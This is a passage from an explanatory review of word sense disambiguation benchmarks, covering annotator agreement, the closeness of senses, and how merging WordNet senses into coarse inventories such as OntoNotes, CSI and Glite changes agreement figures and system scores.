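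The 57% agreement affects WSD most directly, because most specialised systems learn from SemCor. Xu and colleagues' square-root rule implies that, if the two teams were equally accurate, at most 75% of SemCor's labels for these words are correct. Some of the mismatches may be technical, since the teams used different versions of WordNet and Ng and colleagues had to convert one set of labels. The words are also harder than average, and Palmer and colleagues cite 73% agreement for SemCor as a whole.

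Agreement beyond chance was lower still, with an average kappa of 0.317 per word. Raw agreement was slightly higher for nouns than for verbs (58% to 56%), but kappa was lower (0.300 to 0.347), probably because the nouns' uses are more concentrated in a single sense, which makes chance agreement more likely. Kilgarriff wrote that if figures like 57% and 68% were the best people could do, WSD was "a doomed enterprise". He thought people could do better, and designed the Senseval labelling to test this.

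### Why the figures are so far apart

The 95.5% from Senseval measures agreement between two sets of final labels, not between two people. Two or three lexicographers labelled each sentence, and another decided whenever their answers differed. The organisers later repeated this process for four words, with lexicographers who had not seen the data, and compared the final labels from both rounds. Individual lexicographers agreed less often. Palmer and colleagues put the initial agreement within each team between 80% and 90%.

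Independent mistakes alone could produce a gap of that size. As calculated earlier, lexicographers who are each right 90% of the time agree on about 81% of the sentences. A majority vote of three such lexicographers gets about 97% of the labels right, so two sets of labels made this way agree on at least 0.97², or 94%. Adjudication would help much less if the sentences were ambiguous. If lexicographers were split 60/40 between two senses, a vote of three would raise agreement only from 52% to 54%.

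Senseval also scored agreement more generously than the other studies. Lexicographers could give a sentence more than one sense, and two sets of labels that overlapped earned partial credit. Kilgarriff counted 240 partial mismatches and only 7 complete ones, so the two processes gave exactly the same answer for 810 of the 1,057 sentences, or 77%. The 95.5% figure shows that the two sets of labels rarely contradicted each other, but 77% is the fairer figure to compare with studies that count only exact matches.

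The choice of words affects agreement just as much. Running text contains many easy words, and Snyder and Palmer's annotators disagreed at least once on only 38% of the different words in their texts. Many of the words occurred only once or twice, which left little room for disagreement, but the annotators also never disagreed on 43% of the words that occurred more than five times. A study limited to common nouns and verbs leaves out most of these easy cases. Verbs are usually the hardest. In Senseval-3, annotators agreed on 67.8% of verbs, 74.9% of nouns and 78.5% of adjectives. The gap was wider in Senseval-2, where they agreed on 71% of verbs and 85% of nouns and adjectives together.

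Even for the same kind of word, agreement depends on which sentences the organisers pick. Palmer and colleagues had their own annotators relabel some of the Senseval-1 data. Agreement was 81.1% on nine words for which they used every sentence. It was 75.8% on another 26 words, for which they used fifty sentences each and balanced the senses as evenly as they could. Balancing the senses removes much of the agreement that annotators get by defaulting to the most common one. Annotators may also have improved with practice on the longer sets.

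Senseval-1 also benefited from its dictionary, Hector, which had long entries with many examples, and from letting the lexicographers discuss and revise confusing entries before they labelled the final test data. The Senseval-2 annotators discussed the senses much less. The organisers of one Senseval-3 task collected labels through an online interface to avoid the cost of a supervised project, and agreement was 62.8%.

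Murray and Green (2004), in *Lexical knowledge and human disagreement on a WSD task*, measured the lexical ability of 27 people and asked them to judge whether particular senses applied to words from Senseval-2. The difference between two people's levels of ability predicted disagreement, but a person's own level did not. Two people with modest vocabularies may therefore agree with each other about as well as two experts do, and better than an expert and a novice do.

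If that is right, a team of linguists with the same training may agree partly because its members share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence of good labels than it seems. Non-experts can also do very well when the senses are clear. *Making Sense of Word Sense Variation* (Passonneau, Salleb-Aouissi and Ide, 2009) cites an experiment in which paid internet workers chose among three senses of "president" in 177 sentences. A majority vote of three workers was right 99% of the time.

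### Number of senses and closeness of senses

Palmer and colleagues attribute the low agreement on the Senseval-2 verbs to how many senses those verbs have, an average of 16.28 compared with 7.79 for the verbs in Senseval-1. They argue that the annotators were not the problem, because their own annotators reached about 80% on the Senseval-1 data, close to what the original lexicographers had managed. But a verb with sixteen senses is also likely to have some that are very close in meaning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of senses or their similarity lowers agreement.

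If annotators disagree because they lose track of long lists of senses, a benchmark's organisers could show them a few senses at a time and keep the fine distinctions. Shorter lists will not help if the senses are too close together.

In *Number or Nuance* (2010), Brown, Rood and Palmer ran three experiments to separate the two explanations. They chose 40 verbs, each with 3 to 36 WordNet senses, and about 70 sentences per verb. They used both WordNet's senses and those of OntoNotes, a large annotation project that groups related WordNet senses. For example, WordNet has eight senses of "control", and OntoNotes has two: to exercise power or influence over something, and to verify something by comparing it with a standard.

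- In the first experiment, some pairs of annotators used all the WordNet senses of a verb (14.6 on average) and others used the OntoNotes senses (6.2). The WordNet pairs agreed 56% of the time and the OntoNotes pairs 91%.
- The second experiment changed only the length of the list. The researchers took the sentences that had a verb's commonest OntoNotes sense. One pair of annotators saw all the WordNet senses, and another saw only those that belonged to that OntoNotes sense, 5.6 on average. Agreement was 59% with the long list and 53% with the short one, a difference that was not statistically significant.
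- The third compared the short WordNet lists with the OntoNotes lists, which were about equally long. Agreement was 53% and 91%.

The second experiment is the most informative, because its short list left out only senses that were wrong for every sentence, yet this did not improve agreement. Agreement on the short list looks even worse after correcting for chance, since people who guess from a short list agree more often. If guessers picked every sense equally often, kappa would be about 0.56 for the long list and 0.43 for the short one. Annotators seem to rule out the clearly wrong senses easily but have trouble choosing among the few that remain.

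The 91% agreement on OntoNotes is weaker evidence for broad senses than it seems, because its builders selected senses for high agreement. They tested each verb's grouped senses on 50 sentences and, if agreement was below 90%, revised the groups, up to twice. The experiments show that people can agree well on broad senses, but a different grouping that was just as broad might have produced lower agreement.

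The reported effect of coarse senses also seems too small. Brown and colleagues say that, after adjusting for the number of senses, coarse senses raise agreement by 16.2 points in the first experiment and 19.3 in the third. But in the third experiment, average agreement differs by 38 points between coarse and fine senses, and the sense lists are almost the same length, so the adjustment should have changed little. The most likely explanation is that their regression coded the two kinds of sense as −1 and +1. The full difference would then be twice the reported figure, about 32 and 39 points, which fits the averages.

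A second study from the same year, *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, by Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues, found that the number of senses a word has poorly predicts agreement between annotators. For each of ten words, five or six trained undergraduates labelled the same 100 sentences, choosing one WordNet sense per sentence. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

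| Word | WordNet senses | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| time (noun) | 10 | 0.68 |
| long (adjective) | 9 | 0.67 |
| work (noun) | 7 | 0.62 |
| fair (adjective) | 10 | 0.54 |
| quiet (adjective) | 6 | 0.49 |
| land (noun) | 11 | 0.49 |
| show (verb) | 12 | 0.46 |
| tell (verb) | 8 | 0.46 |
| know (verb) | 11 | 0.37 |
| say (verb) | 11 | 0.37 |

"Quiet" has the fewest senses of the ten words, but annotators agreed on it much less than on "time". The correlation between number of senses and agreement was −0.38. Passonneau and colleagues take this to mean the two are unrelated, but ten words are too few to show that, since the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.8 and +0.3. All ten words also had between six and twelve senses, so the study could not measure the effect of a very long list. In a better example from Senseval-1, two rounds of labelling agreed on 95.1% for "shake", which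 had 36 senses in Hector, but on only 88.7% for "generous", which had six.

The two 2010 papers appear to disagree about why agreement varies, but they made different comparisons. Brown and colleagues compared the same verbs under two sense inventories and concluded that, of the two factors they tested, only the fineness of the senses matters. Passonneau and colleagues compared different words under one inventory, WordNet, and attributed the differences in agreement to the meanings of particular words, the contexts in which they occur and the habits of annotators. WordNet's senses are fine in general, but they are much closer together for some words than for others, so one would expect agreement to vary between words even if closeness were the only cause. The papers agree that the number of senses matters little in itself.

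A simple model shows why a long list can be harmless. Suppose annotators always reject the clearly wrong senses. In a share q of the sentences, m senses remain that they cannot tell apart, and they pick one of these at random. In the other sentences, only one sense remains. Two annotators then agree with probability

Ao = 1 − q + q/m.

The formula does not include the number of senses, so a word with many senses can still have high agreement. If a word has twenty senses and annotators have to guess between two of them in a tenth of the sentences, agreement is 95%, whereas if a word has two senses that nobody can tell apart in any sentence, agreement is 50%. Across a whole dictionary, words with more senses will still tend to have lower agreement, because each extra sense may be close to an existing one. This would explain the low agreement on the Senseval-2 verbs.

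Measuring the closeness of senses directly has proved difficult. In their 2009 pilot study, Passonneau and colleagues used a program that scores the similarity of two senses from their definitions and their links to other WordNet entries. For each of six words, they counted the pairs of senses that scored above a fixed threshold. "Long" and "work" had none, "tell" had one, "land" and "show" had three each, and "fair" had five. As expected, annotators agreed most on "long" and "work".

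The larger study does not confirm that close senses lower agreement. It set a separate threshold for closeness for each word, based on the average similarity of that word's senses, so it could not compare closeness between words. By this measure, "land" had the smallest share of close pairs among the three nouns but also the lowest agreement. The evidence that closeness lowers agreement therefore comes mainly from the experiments with verbs and from the senses that people confuse.

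Annotators' individual habits also account for some of the disagreement. One annotator, who had joined late, treated phrases such as "in the long term" as fixed expressions with their own meaning. Without that person's labels, alpha for "long" would have been 0.80 instead of 0.67. Alpha for a given word is also not very stable across studies. In the pilot, which used 50 different sentences and a partly different group of annotators, alpha for "land" was 0.26, about half its value in the second study.

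### Pairs of senses that people confuse

The noun "change" shows how disagreement can concentrate in one part of an entry. The two teams agreed on only 38% of Ng and colleagues' 111 sentences with this word, and kappa was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Two of the seven senses the teams used concern money (coins, and the balance you get back when you pay too much). The other five are an event in which something alters, the difference between two states, the act of altering something, the result of an alteration, and a thing that is different. All the disagreements were between senses in the same group.

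Several of the five alteration senses differ in whether they refer to an activity or its product. Many English nouns can refer to both, and readers often don't need to choose between them. In the pilot study, six annotators labelled "work" in a sentence about a plastic surgeon who "did some minor OK semi-major facial work on me". Four chose the activity of making something, and two chose the product of someone's effort. Both senses fit, because the surgeon operated and the operation had a result. In a sentence about work that a group of scientists had "performed", the verb indicated the activity, and all six annotators agreed.

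Other pairs of senses differ in how general they are. A speaker in the same data recalls growing up with "five acres of land up against a hillside". Three annotators chose WordNet's sense for an extensive property, two chose the ground on which real estate stands, and one chose the solid part of the earth's surface. All three senses apply to the five acres, so the annotators disagreed only about how specific the label should be, which can't be determined from the sentence.

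Sometimes two senses have nearly the same definition. Annotators had more trouble with the adjective "national" than with almost any other word in Senseval-3. Snyder and Palmer report that in six of its seven occurrences, one annotator chose "limited to or in the interests of a particular nation", while the other chose "concerned with or applicable to or belonging to an entire nation or country". The first sense seems intended to contrast with "international" and the second with "local", but the annotators had to infer this because it isn't in WordNet's definitions.

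The two annotators agreed on the sense of "national" one time in seven, whereas choosing at random between the two senses would have produced agreement about half the time. Their agreement was this low because each consistently applied a different interpretation, a pattern that carelessness would not produce. One more line in the guidelines might have brought them to full agreement without improving their understanding of the sentences.

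Annotators split in a similar way over the verb "show". In a sentence about experiments with injecting DNA into the skin, three annotators chose "establish the validity of something, as by an example, explanation or experiment", and three chose "provide evidence for". These senses differ only in the strength of the claim, since establishing something usually involves providing evidence for it. Passonneau and colleagues suspect that the word "experiment" in the first definition led some annotators to choose it. If so, a definition's wording can influence annotators separately from its meaning.

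Literal and figurative senses cause relatively little disagreement. When Ng and colleagues merged the senses that their two teams tended to confuse, "air" as a gas stayed separate from "air" as an aura, as did "light" as illumination from "light" as a perspective. Disagreement arises when a sentence supports both a physical and an abstract reading. For "a long and involved chapter" in the pilot data, three annotators took "long" as length in space, two as length in time, and one as longer than normal or necessary. A chapter's length can mean either how many pages it has or how long it takes to read. For "18 long months", all six annotators chose length in time.

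From examples like these, Passonneau and colleagues propose that agreement is higher when the context is specific, when the senses are concrete, and when the senses are far apart in meaning. All six annotators agreed on "land" when the sentence was about India, and on "show" when it described a painting by El Greco. The researchers looked for such examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the proposal but don't test it. Still, the proposal explains why the same two senses may be easy to separate in one sentence but impossible to separate in another, which the closeness of the senses alone can't explain.

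### Whether words have separate senses

Some lexicographers go further and think annotators struggle because meanings do not come in separate units at all. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008; first published in 1997) takes its title from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins. Its argument starts with the tests linguists have proposed for deciding whether a word has two meanings or one general meaning. In "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes", both women brought a fish or both brought a weapon, but the sentence can't mean that they brought one of each, so "pike" has two senses. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick", one man may have raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has a single sense that covers both.

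These examples are easy to judge without a test. But people are unsure whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that she bought plants and he bought food, and Kilgarriff argues that the tests fail in such cases. Informants give conflicting answers, and the same person may accept the mixed reading in one sentence and reject it in another.

According to Kilgarriff, lexicographers collect examples of a word in context, sort them into groups that seem to belong together, and try to describe what each group has in common. At every step they decide whether to lump similar uses together or split them, and often the opposite decision would have been just as good. Buyers expect a dictionary to list distinct meanings, so dictionaries list them whether or not the word has them. Kilgarriff cites Patrick Hanks, who studied the verb "climb" and found dictionary conventions inadequate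 for it. Hanks wanted to describe a word through its typical uses and how other uses depart from them, without drawing firm borders.

In this view, the basic facts are the individual uses of a word, and senses are groups of those uses that someone has made for a purpose. A general English dictionary can give "handbag" a single sense, but a dictionary for music journalists in the early 1990s would have needed a second, for a genre of dance music. Kilgarriff concludes that no single list of senses can suit every task.

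Dictionaries differ in how they divide a word into senses. Palmer and colleagues note that Hector has 15 senses of "bury" where WordNet 1.7 has 6. Hector also distinguishes between shaking hands with someone, shaking one's fist and shaking one's head, and WordNet does not. The researchers say no known method would lead two lexicographers, working independently, to the same set of senses for a word.

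Annotators have to choose one sense of a word even where ordinary readers may not. Kilgarriff takes an example from a study of the noun "sanction", which can mean a punishment or an endorsement. A writer calls religion an "engine of vindication, enforcement, sanction", and the neighbouring words support both meanings. Yet readers do not find the phrase confusing, and they seem to take "sanction" to mean something like "authority".

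Kilgarriff himself gave the best reply to his essay two years later. The repeated labelling in Senseval showed that, whatever senses are, trained people with a good dictionary can apply them consistently, and he thought this was enough to justify the task. The two positions are compatible because he had denied that a language has one true list of senses, while the experiment shows that people can follow a particular list once someone has written it. His essay even allows for this, since it defines two uses as sharing a dictionary sense if the lexicographer would have put them in the same group.

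Many distinctions pass that test easily. The two rounds of Senseval labelling agreed 99.4% of the time on "sack", which had twelve senses. Kilgarriff chose "handbag" to show how far a word's meaning can stretch, yet about 97% of the 715 examples had the ordinary meaning. The sceptics' argument is strongest for pairs such as the two senses of "national", and weak for pairs such as "change" meaning coins and "change" meaning an alteration.

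The Senseval result is also a limited defence of current benchmarks because it covers only four words, tagged by professional lexicographers using a dictionary with fuller entries than WordNet's. When the two rounds disagreed, it was usually over the same sort of pair of close senses. For "Give plants generous root space", the tag was "abundant; copious" in one round and a sense meaning "spacious" in the other, which in Hector applies only to rooms and buildings.

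Brown and colleagues take the low agreement on WordNet's finer verb senses as a sign that the senses are unsuitable, and favour broader ones. Snyder and Palmer also wanted broader senses, along with definitions that state how each sense differs from its neighbours. Erk, Gaylord and McCarthy (2013) explored a third option, letting annotators rate how well each sense fits. Better definitions are the least disruptive change, and for a pair like the senses of "national" they would probably raise agreement a good deal. But the benchmark would then partly measure whether a system had learned the lexicographers' rule, and a system could understand every sentence about national affairs without knowing that rule.

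## What merging fine senses does to agreement and scores

Several projects have tried using broader senses, the remedy that Brown and colleagues favour. They sort a word's fine senses into groups and treat each group as one coarse sense. If one annotator labels "change" as the act of altering something and another labels it as the result, they count as agreeing when both senses are in the same group.

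Researchers can measure the effect of merging senses in two ways. They can have annotators label the text afresh with the coarse senses, as Brown and colleagues did with the OntoNotes verbs. Or they can regrade the existing fine-grained labels, counting two as equal when they fall in the same group. Regrading takes less work, but it can't lower agreement, however bad the grouping, because two people who chose the same fine sense have also chosen the same coarse one. Nor can it lower a system's accuracy. A rise after regrading is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the grouping is good.

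### Three ways to group senses

In *Meaningful Clustering of Senses Helps Boost Word Sense Disambiguation Performance*, Navigli (2006) grouped WordNet senses using the Oxford Dictionary of English. The Oxford dictionary lists narrower subsenses under broad core senses, whereas WordNet has a flat list. WordNet senses that match the same Oxford core sense go into one group. Ideally, this reduces WordNet's six senses of the noun "race" to four. The senses for any competition and a contest of speed merge, as do those for people of supposedly common stock and a division of a biological species. The other two senses, the air behind a propeller and a canal for a current of water, each stay separate.

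A program matched the senses by first describing each one with the words in its definition, its broader term and its subject labels. It then worked out which WordNet sense each of those words had, and matched each WordNet sense to the Oxford sense with the densest links to it. Its choice agreed with that of human annotators for 78% of senses. Merging senses this way reduced the average number of senses per ambiguous word in WordNet from 3.14 to 2.09.

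With these groups, the score of the best system on the Senseval-3 texts rose from 65.2% to 77.9%. The first-sense baseline, which ignores the sentence, rose even more, from 62.4% to 76.9%, so the system's lead fell from 2.8 points to 1.0.

OntoNotes relied instead on linguists, who arranged a word's senses in a tree, with the broadest distinctions at the root and single WordNet senses at the tips, and then grouped the senses on the same branch (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006). WordNet has 22 senses of the verb "drive". One OntoNotes group covers operating or travelling in a vehicle. Another covers forcing something into a position or state, and includes driving back invaders, driving someone mad and driving a nail. Hitting a golf ball belongs to a third group, for making an object move fast by striking it. Another linguist might well have put driving a nail in this third group.

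The paper's subtitle, "The 90% Solution", refers to the annotator agreement a grouping must reach before the project accepts it. Hovy and colleagues report that annotators worked at least three times as fast with grouped senses. A system trained on the new labels reached 86.3% on verbs, about 10% better than its developers had achieved with fine senses.

Both of these methods group the senses of one word at a time. Lacerra, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, made the Coarse Sense Inventory, a set of 45 labels that apply across the whole vocabulary. Three linguists combined the 1,075 categories of Roget's thesaurus into broad subjects. For example, the categories for judges, juries and lawyers became a single label for law and crime. Annotators attached labels to about 8,000 synsets by hand, and an existing set of subject labels supplied most of the rest. A synset can have more than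 one label, as the synset for "treaty" has both law and politics.

Three linguists who had not worked on the CSI labels annotated 200 words from SemCor. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that allows several answers per item, was 0.51 with WordNet senses and 0.81 with CSI. This is better evidence than regrading their WordNet answers would have been, because they chose among the coarse labels directly and could have agreed less.

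Having fewer choices doesn't by itself explain the result. Lacerra and colleagues also tried two older sets of labels. WordNet Domains assigns synsets to about 200 subjects, and the supersenses are the lexicographers' files whose numbers appear in WordNet's sense keys. On the usual test sets, both leave fewer labels per word than CSI does (2.1 and 2.3 on average, against 2.7), yet agreement was only 0.74 and 0.69. This may be partly because the labels are less apt. In one sentence about parked cars, WordNet Domains labels "cars" as tourism.

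| Grouping | Agreement with fine senses | Agreement with coarse senses | System score, fine | System score, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigli's Oxford groups | Not measured | Not measured | 65.2% | 77.9% |
| OntoNotes verbs | 56% | 91% | About 10% lower | 86.3% |
| CSI | κ = 0.51 | κ = 0.81 | Below 80% | 85.9% |

Only the two scores in the first row come from the same answers to the same items. The fine score for CSI is the level that no WordNet-based system had passed when Lacerra and colleagues wrote their paper.

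Navigli's sense groups became the starting point for a coarse-grained task at SemEval-2007, which gave researchers a standard test. It was separate from the fine-grained task whose items are in ALL. In 2021 Loureiro and others regraded ALL with CSI labels. According to Philippov and colleagues, Loureiro's team found that BERT, an early language model, came close to the human ceiling on selected nouns when it had ideal training data. They concluded that whether WSD is solved depends on how fine the senses are, and that it wasn't solved even with coarse ones.

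### What a random grouping would add

To judge a grouping by the scores it produces, one has to know what an arbitrary grouping would have done. Snow, Prakash and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Merge Word Senses*, worked this out. Suppose a word has N senses and a system picks a wrong one. There are N(N − 1) ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and a group of size |c| contains |c|(|c| − 1) of these pairs. If the senses were shuffled among groups of fixed sizes, the probability that the wrong answer would land in the same group as the right one is

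Σ |c|(|c| − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The six senses of "race" are in groups of 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the probability that two different senses picked at random share a group is 4/30, or 13%. A system that is right 65% of the time would therefore gain about 0.35 × 0.13, or nearly five points, even if the senses were grouped at random. With two groups of three, the probability would be 40% and the gain 14 points.

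Snow and colleagues trained a program on experts' groupings to predict which senses belong together, and used it to merge senses throughout WordNet. This raised the best Senseval-3 system's score from 65.2% to 77.0%. Random groups of the same sizes would have raised it to 73.5%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on which senses were merged. The program's groups beat the random ones by an average of 3.6 points for the top three systems, at the number of merges where their advantage was largest.

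Navigli ran a similar check with 100 random groupings, leaving out words that had only one sense left after merging (nearly a third of the items). The best system averaged 64.6% with the random groups and 70.8% with the real ones. Lacerra and colleagues ran no such control for CSI. They were more interested in how useful the labels were, and the formula needs groups that don't overlap. It is therefore unknown how much of CSI's 85.9% comes simply from having fewer senses to choose from.

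Experts also disagree about which senses to merge. OntoNotes and the earlier groups that Palmer and colleagues made for Senseval-2 have 2,116 pairs of noun senses in common. Both projects merged 121 of these pairs. They disagreed on another 236, which one project merged and the other kept separate. For verbs, both projects merged 351 pairs and disagreed on 682.

Snow and colleagues found contradictions even within the Senseval-2 groups. "Require" and "need" share two synsets, one for requiring something as useful or proper and one for having need of it. The linguists merged the two under "require" and kept them apart under "need". The Senseval-2 groups contained 178 such conflicts, compared with one in OntoNotes. So coarse senses raise agreement partly because the inventory's builders have already settled, sometimes arbitrarily, questions on which annotators would have disagreed.

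### Three lexicographers and 363 doubtful items

The most detailed test of merging uses the judgements of lexEN's three lexicographers, whom Philippov and colleagues call RF, PW and PH. The lexicographers judged 363 items that a panel of models had flagged as doubtful. They were told to be as precise as WordNet allowed, even where a learner's dictionary would combine two nearly identical definitions.

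Without collecting new labels, Philippov and colleagues then regraded these choices with a coarse inventory called Glite, which groups the 10,412 WordNet senses that occur as candidates in the test into 6,505 concepts.

| | Fine WordNet senses | Glite senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| RF and PW agree | 57.3% | 75.5% |
| RF and PH agree | 46.8% | 68.9% |
| PW and PH agree | 59.0% | 79.1% |
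| Fleiss's kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |

One item is the word "evidence" in a news report about a court ruling, which found that "there was no evidence the jury was driven by passion". RF and PW chose the everyday sense, a basis for belief or disbelief. PH chose the legal sense, the means by which a trial establishes or disproves an alleged fact, because the context is a court ruling. RF's reason for choosing the everyday sense was that this evidence was not part of a trial. At the fine level, one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees. Glite puts both senses in one group, so all three pairs agree and the item counts as unanimous.

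RF seems to have the better argument, because the sentence is about how the jury behaved, and nobody had presented that to the jury as evidence. If RF is right, the choice between the fine senses had a correct answer, and merging them hid a mistake.

More care wouldn't have resolved the disagreement over the verb "say", because the newspaper article doesn't contain the answer. The article quotes a scientist with the words "says Ray White", and the reviewers divided between WordNet's senses for putting something into words, uttering it aloud and stating it as an opinion. PW couldn't tell whether the quotation came from speech or writing, and PH saw no proof that White had said it aloud. Merging the senses removes this disagreement as well as the previous one, and the agreement figures don't distinguish between them.

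Grouping the senses made the reviewers unanimous on 100 of the 234 items on which they had differed. On 72 of the other 134, one or two reviewers had said that no answer was possible, usually because WordNet lacked a suitable sense, which no grouping can fix. On the remaining 62, about 17% of all items, all three reviewers named a sense and still disagreed at the coarse level.

Merging raised unanimity most for verbs, from 29.7% to 67.0%. For adjectives, it rose from 32.7% to 55.1%. At the fine level, the reviewers were unanimous on 52.5% of items with two candidate senses but on only 27% of those with eight or more. At the coarse level, unanimity stayed between 59% and 74% whatever the number of candidates. If long lists had led the reviewers to pick clearly wrong senses, coarse agreement should have fallen as the lists grew. The pattern supports Brown and colleagues' view that close senses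 cause the disagreement.

These percentages cover only the doubtful items. The reviewers did not see the other 4,554 items in lexEN, which are presumably much easier, so 35.5% should not be taken as an estimate of how often lexicographers agree on ordinary text.

### How much of the rise is mechanical

Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement, which is more likely when reviewers have fewer senses to choose from. The version in the table barely makes this correction because it pools the senses of all words into one list of categories, as if a reviewer guessing the sense of "evidence" might choose a sense of "say". Expected chance agreement is then below 2%, so kappa is almost the same as raw agreement.

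Philippov and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a separate chance level for each item, assuming that a guesser picks every candidate equally often. Merging reduces the average number of candidates from 7.7 to 4.2, which raises average chance agreement from 21% to 37%. The average pair of reviewers agreed 54.4% of the time before merging and 74.5% after. Putting these averages into the formula for kappa gives about

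(0.544 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.42 before, and (0.745 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.60 after.

The exact figures are 0.43 and 0.60, a rise of 0.17 instead of 0.20, so most of the rise remains. The correction is still slightly too small because the reviewers chose among fine senses, and someone who picks fine senses at random will pick from a large group more often than from a small one.

The random-grouping control is a stricter test. For each word, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses among the Glite groups 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. They measured the effect on the reviewers' kappa and on the accuracy of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. They calculated accuracy on the 307 reviewed items that still had a gold label.

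| | Average rise with random groups | Rise with Glite groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the three models | 9.2 to 9.8 points | 19.2 to 21.8 points |
| Fleiss's kappa of the reviewers | 0.093 | 0.203 |

A little under half of each rise is mechanical. None of the 1,000 random groupings did as well as the real one on any of these measures, so the rest is not luck. The mechanical share is smaller than the 70% in Snow and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the reviewers and recent models rarely confuse unrelated senses, so grouping senses by meaning removes more of their differences.

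The control shows that people and models mostly confuse senses with related meanings, but it doesn't show that the differences between those senses are unreal. Any sensible grouping by meaning would beat a shuffle that puts coins in with alterations, even if a careful reader could draw every distinction the sensible grouping erased.

Another reason for caution about the size of the effect is that most of the paper's authors work at Glite, the company that made the inventory of the same name for its language-learning product. They disclose this as a competing interest. PH, one of the three lexicographers, is also a co-author. However, the inventory existed before the study, and the authors have published the part that covers the test.

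They also regraded everything with three public inventories that they don't control:

| Inventory | Average senses per word | Models' accuracy on the 307 items | Reviewers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine WordNet | 5.50 | 66.3% | 0.537 |
| Glite | 3.34 | 87.0% | 0.740 |
| CSI | 4.40 | 78.3% | 0.645 |
| Supersenses | 2.86 | 80.7% | 0.683 |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 81.2% | 0.575 |

Agreement and accuracy rise with every inventory. Both rise most with Glite, even though supersenses and WordNet Domains merge more senses. With Glite, 43% of the disputed items became unanimous, compared with between 26% and 38% with the other inventories. The kappas are not strictly comparable, because the public inventories use the same labels for many words, which raises chance agreement. Philippov and colleagues repeated the random control for CSI and got the same outcome as for Glite. They report no such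 control for supersenses or WordNet Domains, and the small rise in kappa with WordNet Domains could be entirely a mechanical effect of merging.

The authors say Glite leads because it divides words more as professional lexicographers do. They compared the inventories with the consensus of five dictionaries on 100 ambiguous words. Glite matched the consensus 76.5% of the time, CSI 72.9%, and the other two about 58%. That is a fair defence of Glite as an inventory, though its lead over CSI is small. Merging senses raises agreement with or without the company's grouping, but the grouping affects the size of the increase.

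### What merging throws away

If every word had only one sense, annotators would always agree and every system would score 100%. Supersenses come close to this for adjectives, nearly all of which share one label. Lacerra and colleagues point out that "bright" gets the same label in "a bright student" and "a bright light". Nobody can get such an item wrong, so a right answer doesn't show whether a system understood the sentence.

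Merging senses makes a correct answer easier to get but less informative. If the six senses of "race" were equally common, identifying the right sense would provide log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits of information. Identifying the right group out of Navigli's four would provide 1.92 bits, about a quarter less.

Lacerra and colleagues try to balance accuracy against the number of senses by taking the geometric mean of a system's F1 and the average number of choices it faces. CSI does best on this measure, with 1.51 against 1.36 for WordNet Domains and 1.38 for supersenses. But the measure can't be used to decide when to stop merging, because it gives credit for every extra sense, including those that people don't apply consistently. A system that chose correctly among five fine senses only 70% of the time would score √(0.70 × 5), or 1.87, which is higher than all three.

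Merging can also remove distinctions that people apply consistently. In one lexEN item, "negotiation" appears in a phrase about a 180-page negotiation text. All three lexicographers independently chose the sense of the activity of negotiating, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all chose the sense of a discussion intended to produce an agreement. Glite puts both senses in one group, so the models' answer is correct at the coarse level, and the test no longer includes a distinction on which the experts were unanimous.

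Whether that matters depends on what the senses are for. A search engine can probably ignore the difference between negotiating and a negotiation. Snow and colleagues suggest that fine senses may help language learners with subtle distinctions, although Glite's inventory for learners is coarse. A dictionary maker needs to know whether a use of "evidence" belongs under the legal definition. A translator into French has to decide whether "know" means knowing a fact (*savoir*) or being acquainted with someone (*connaître*), and a benchmark that merged the two could not show whether a system can make that choice. A translator would seldom need the distinction between the two senses of "say".

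Professional dictionaries merge senses less than Glite does. For the 100 words compared, the five dictionaries averaged 3.24 senses per word, compared with 2.86 for Glite and 4.44 for WordNet. The dictionaries' editors evidently thought readers could use some of the distinctions Glite drops, though not all of WordNet's.

Coarse scoring also makes systems harder to tell apart. On all of lexEN, GPT-5.5 rises from 95.6% to 98.7% and ConSeC from 84.9% to 93.9%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10.7 points to 4.8. The first-sense baseline, which ignores context, gains 15 points, from 61.6% to 76.6%. Some of the lost gap came from distinctions nobody can reproduce, but some came from sentences like the one about the negotiation text, where one fine sense was correct and a better system could have found it.

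Benchmark builders can avoid part of this loss by collecting fine labels and publishing the groupings separately, as Philippov and colleagues do. Users can then convert the fine labels to coarse ones with a lookup table, whereas they would have to reread the sentence to recover a fine sense from a coarse label. However, annotation is slower, and annotators must still choose between the senses "uttering aloud" and "stating an opinion" when the text gives them no reason to prefer either.

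## How much of a test set is ambiguous

Many test items require no disambiguation because the word has only one sense in WordNet. Maru and colleagues count 1,301 such items among the 7,253 in ALL, or 18%. A system that picks from WordNet's list cannot get these wrong, so they add 18 percentage points to its score regardless of how well it disambiguates.

To find the score on ambiguous items alone, subtract the one-sense items from both the correct answers and the total. ESCHER scores 80.7% on ALL, which is about 5,853 correct answers. Without the 1,301 free ones it has 4,552 out of 5,952, or 76.5%. In general, if S is the overall score and m the share of one-sense items,

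score on ambiguous items = (S − m) / (1 − m).

Weaker systems lose more. The first-sense baseline drops from 65.2% to 57.6%, so ESCHER's lead over it grows from 15.5 points to 18.9.

Excluding items with only one possible sense can lower a score much more on part of a test set than on the whole. ESCHER scores 75.0% on the 1,138 items whose gold sense never occurs in SemCor, its training data, but 448 of those items have only one possible sense. On the other 690, it scores about 59%.

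ALL_NEW and lexEN leave out one-sense items, so their scores don't need the correction, but they are harder to compare with scores on ALL. ESCHER scored 80.7 on ALL and 81.6 on ALL_NEW. Removing easy items lowered its score to 78.3 on the remaining 4,917 items with their old labels, and correcting those labels raised it to 81.6.

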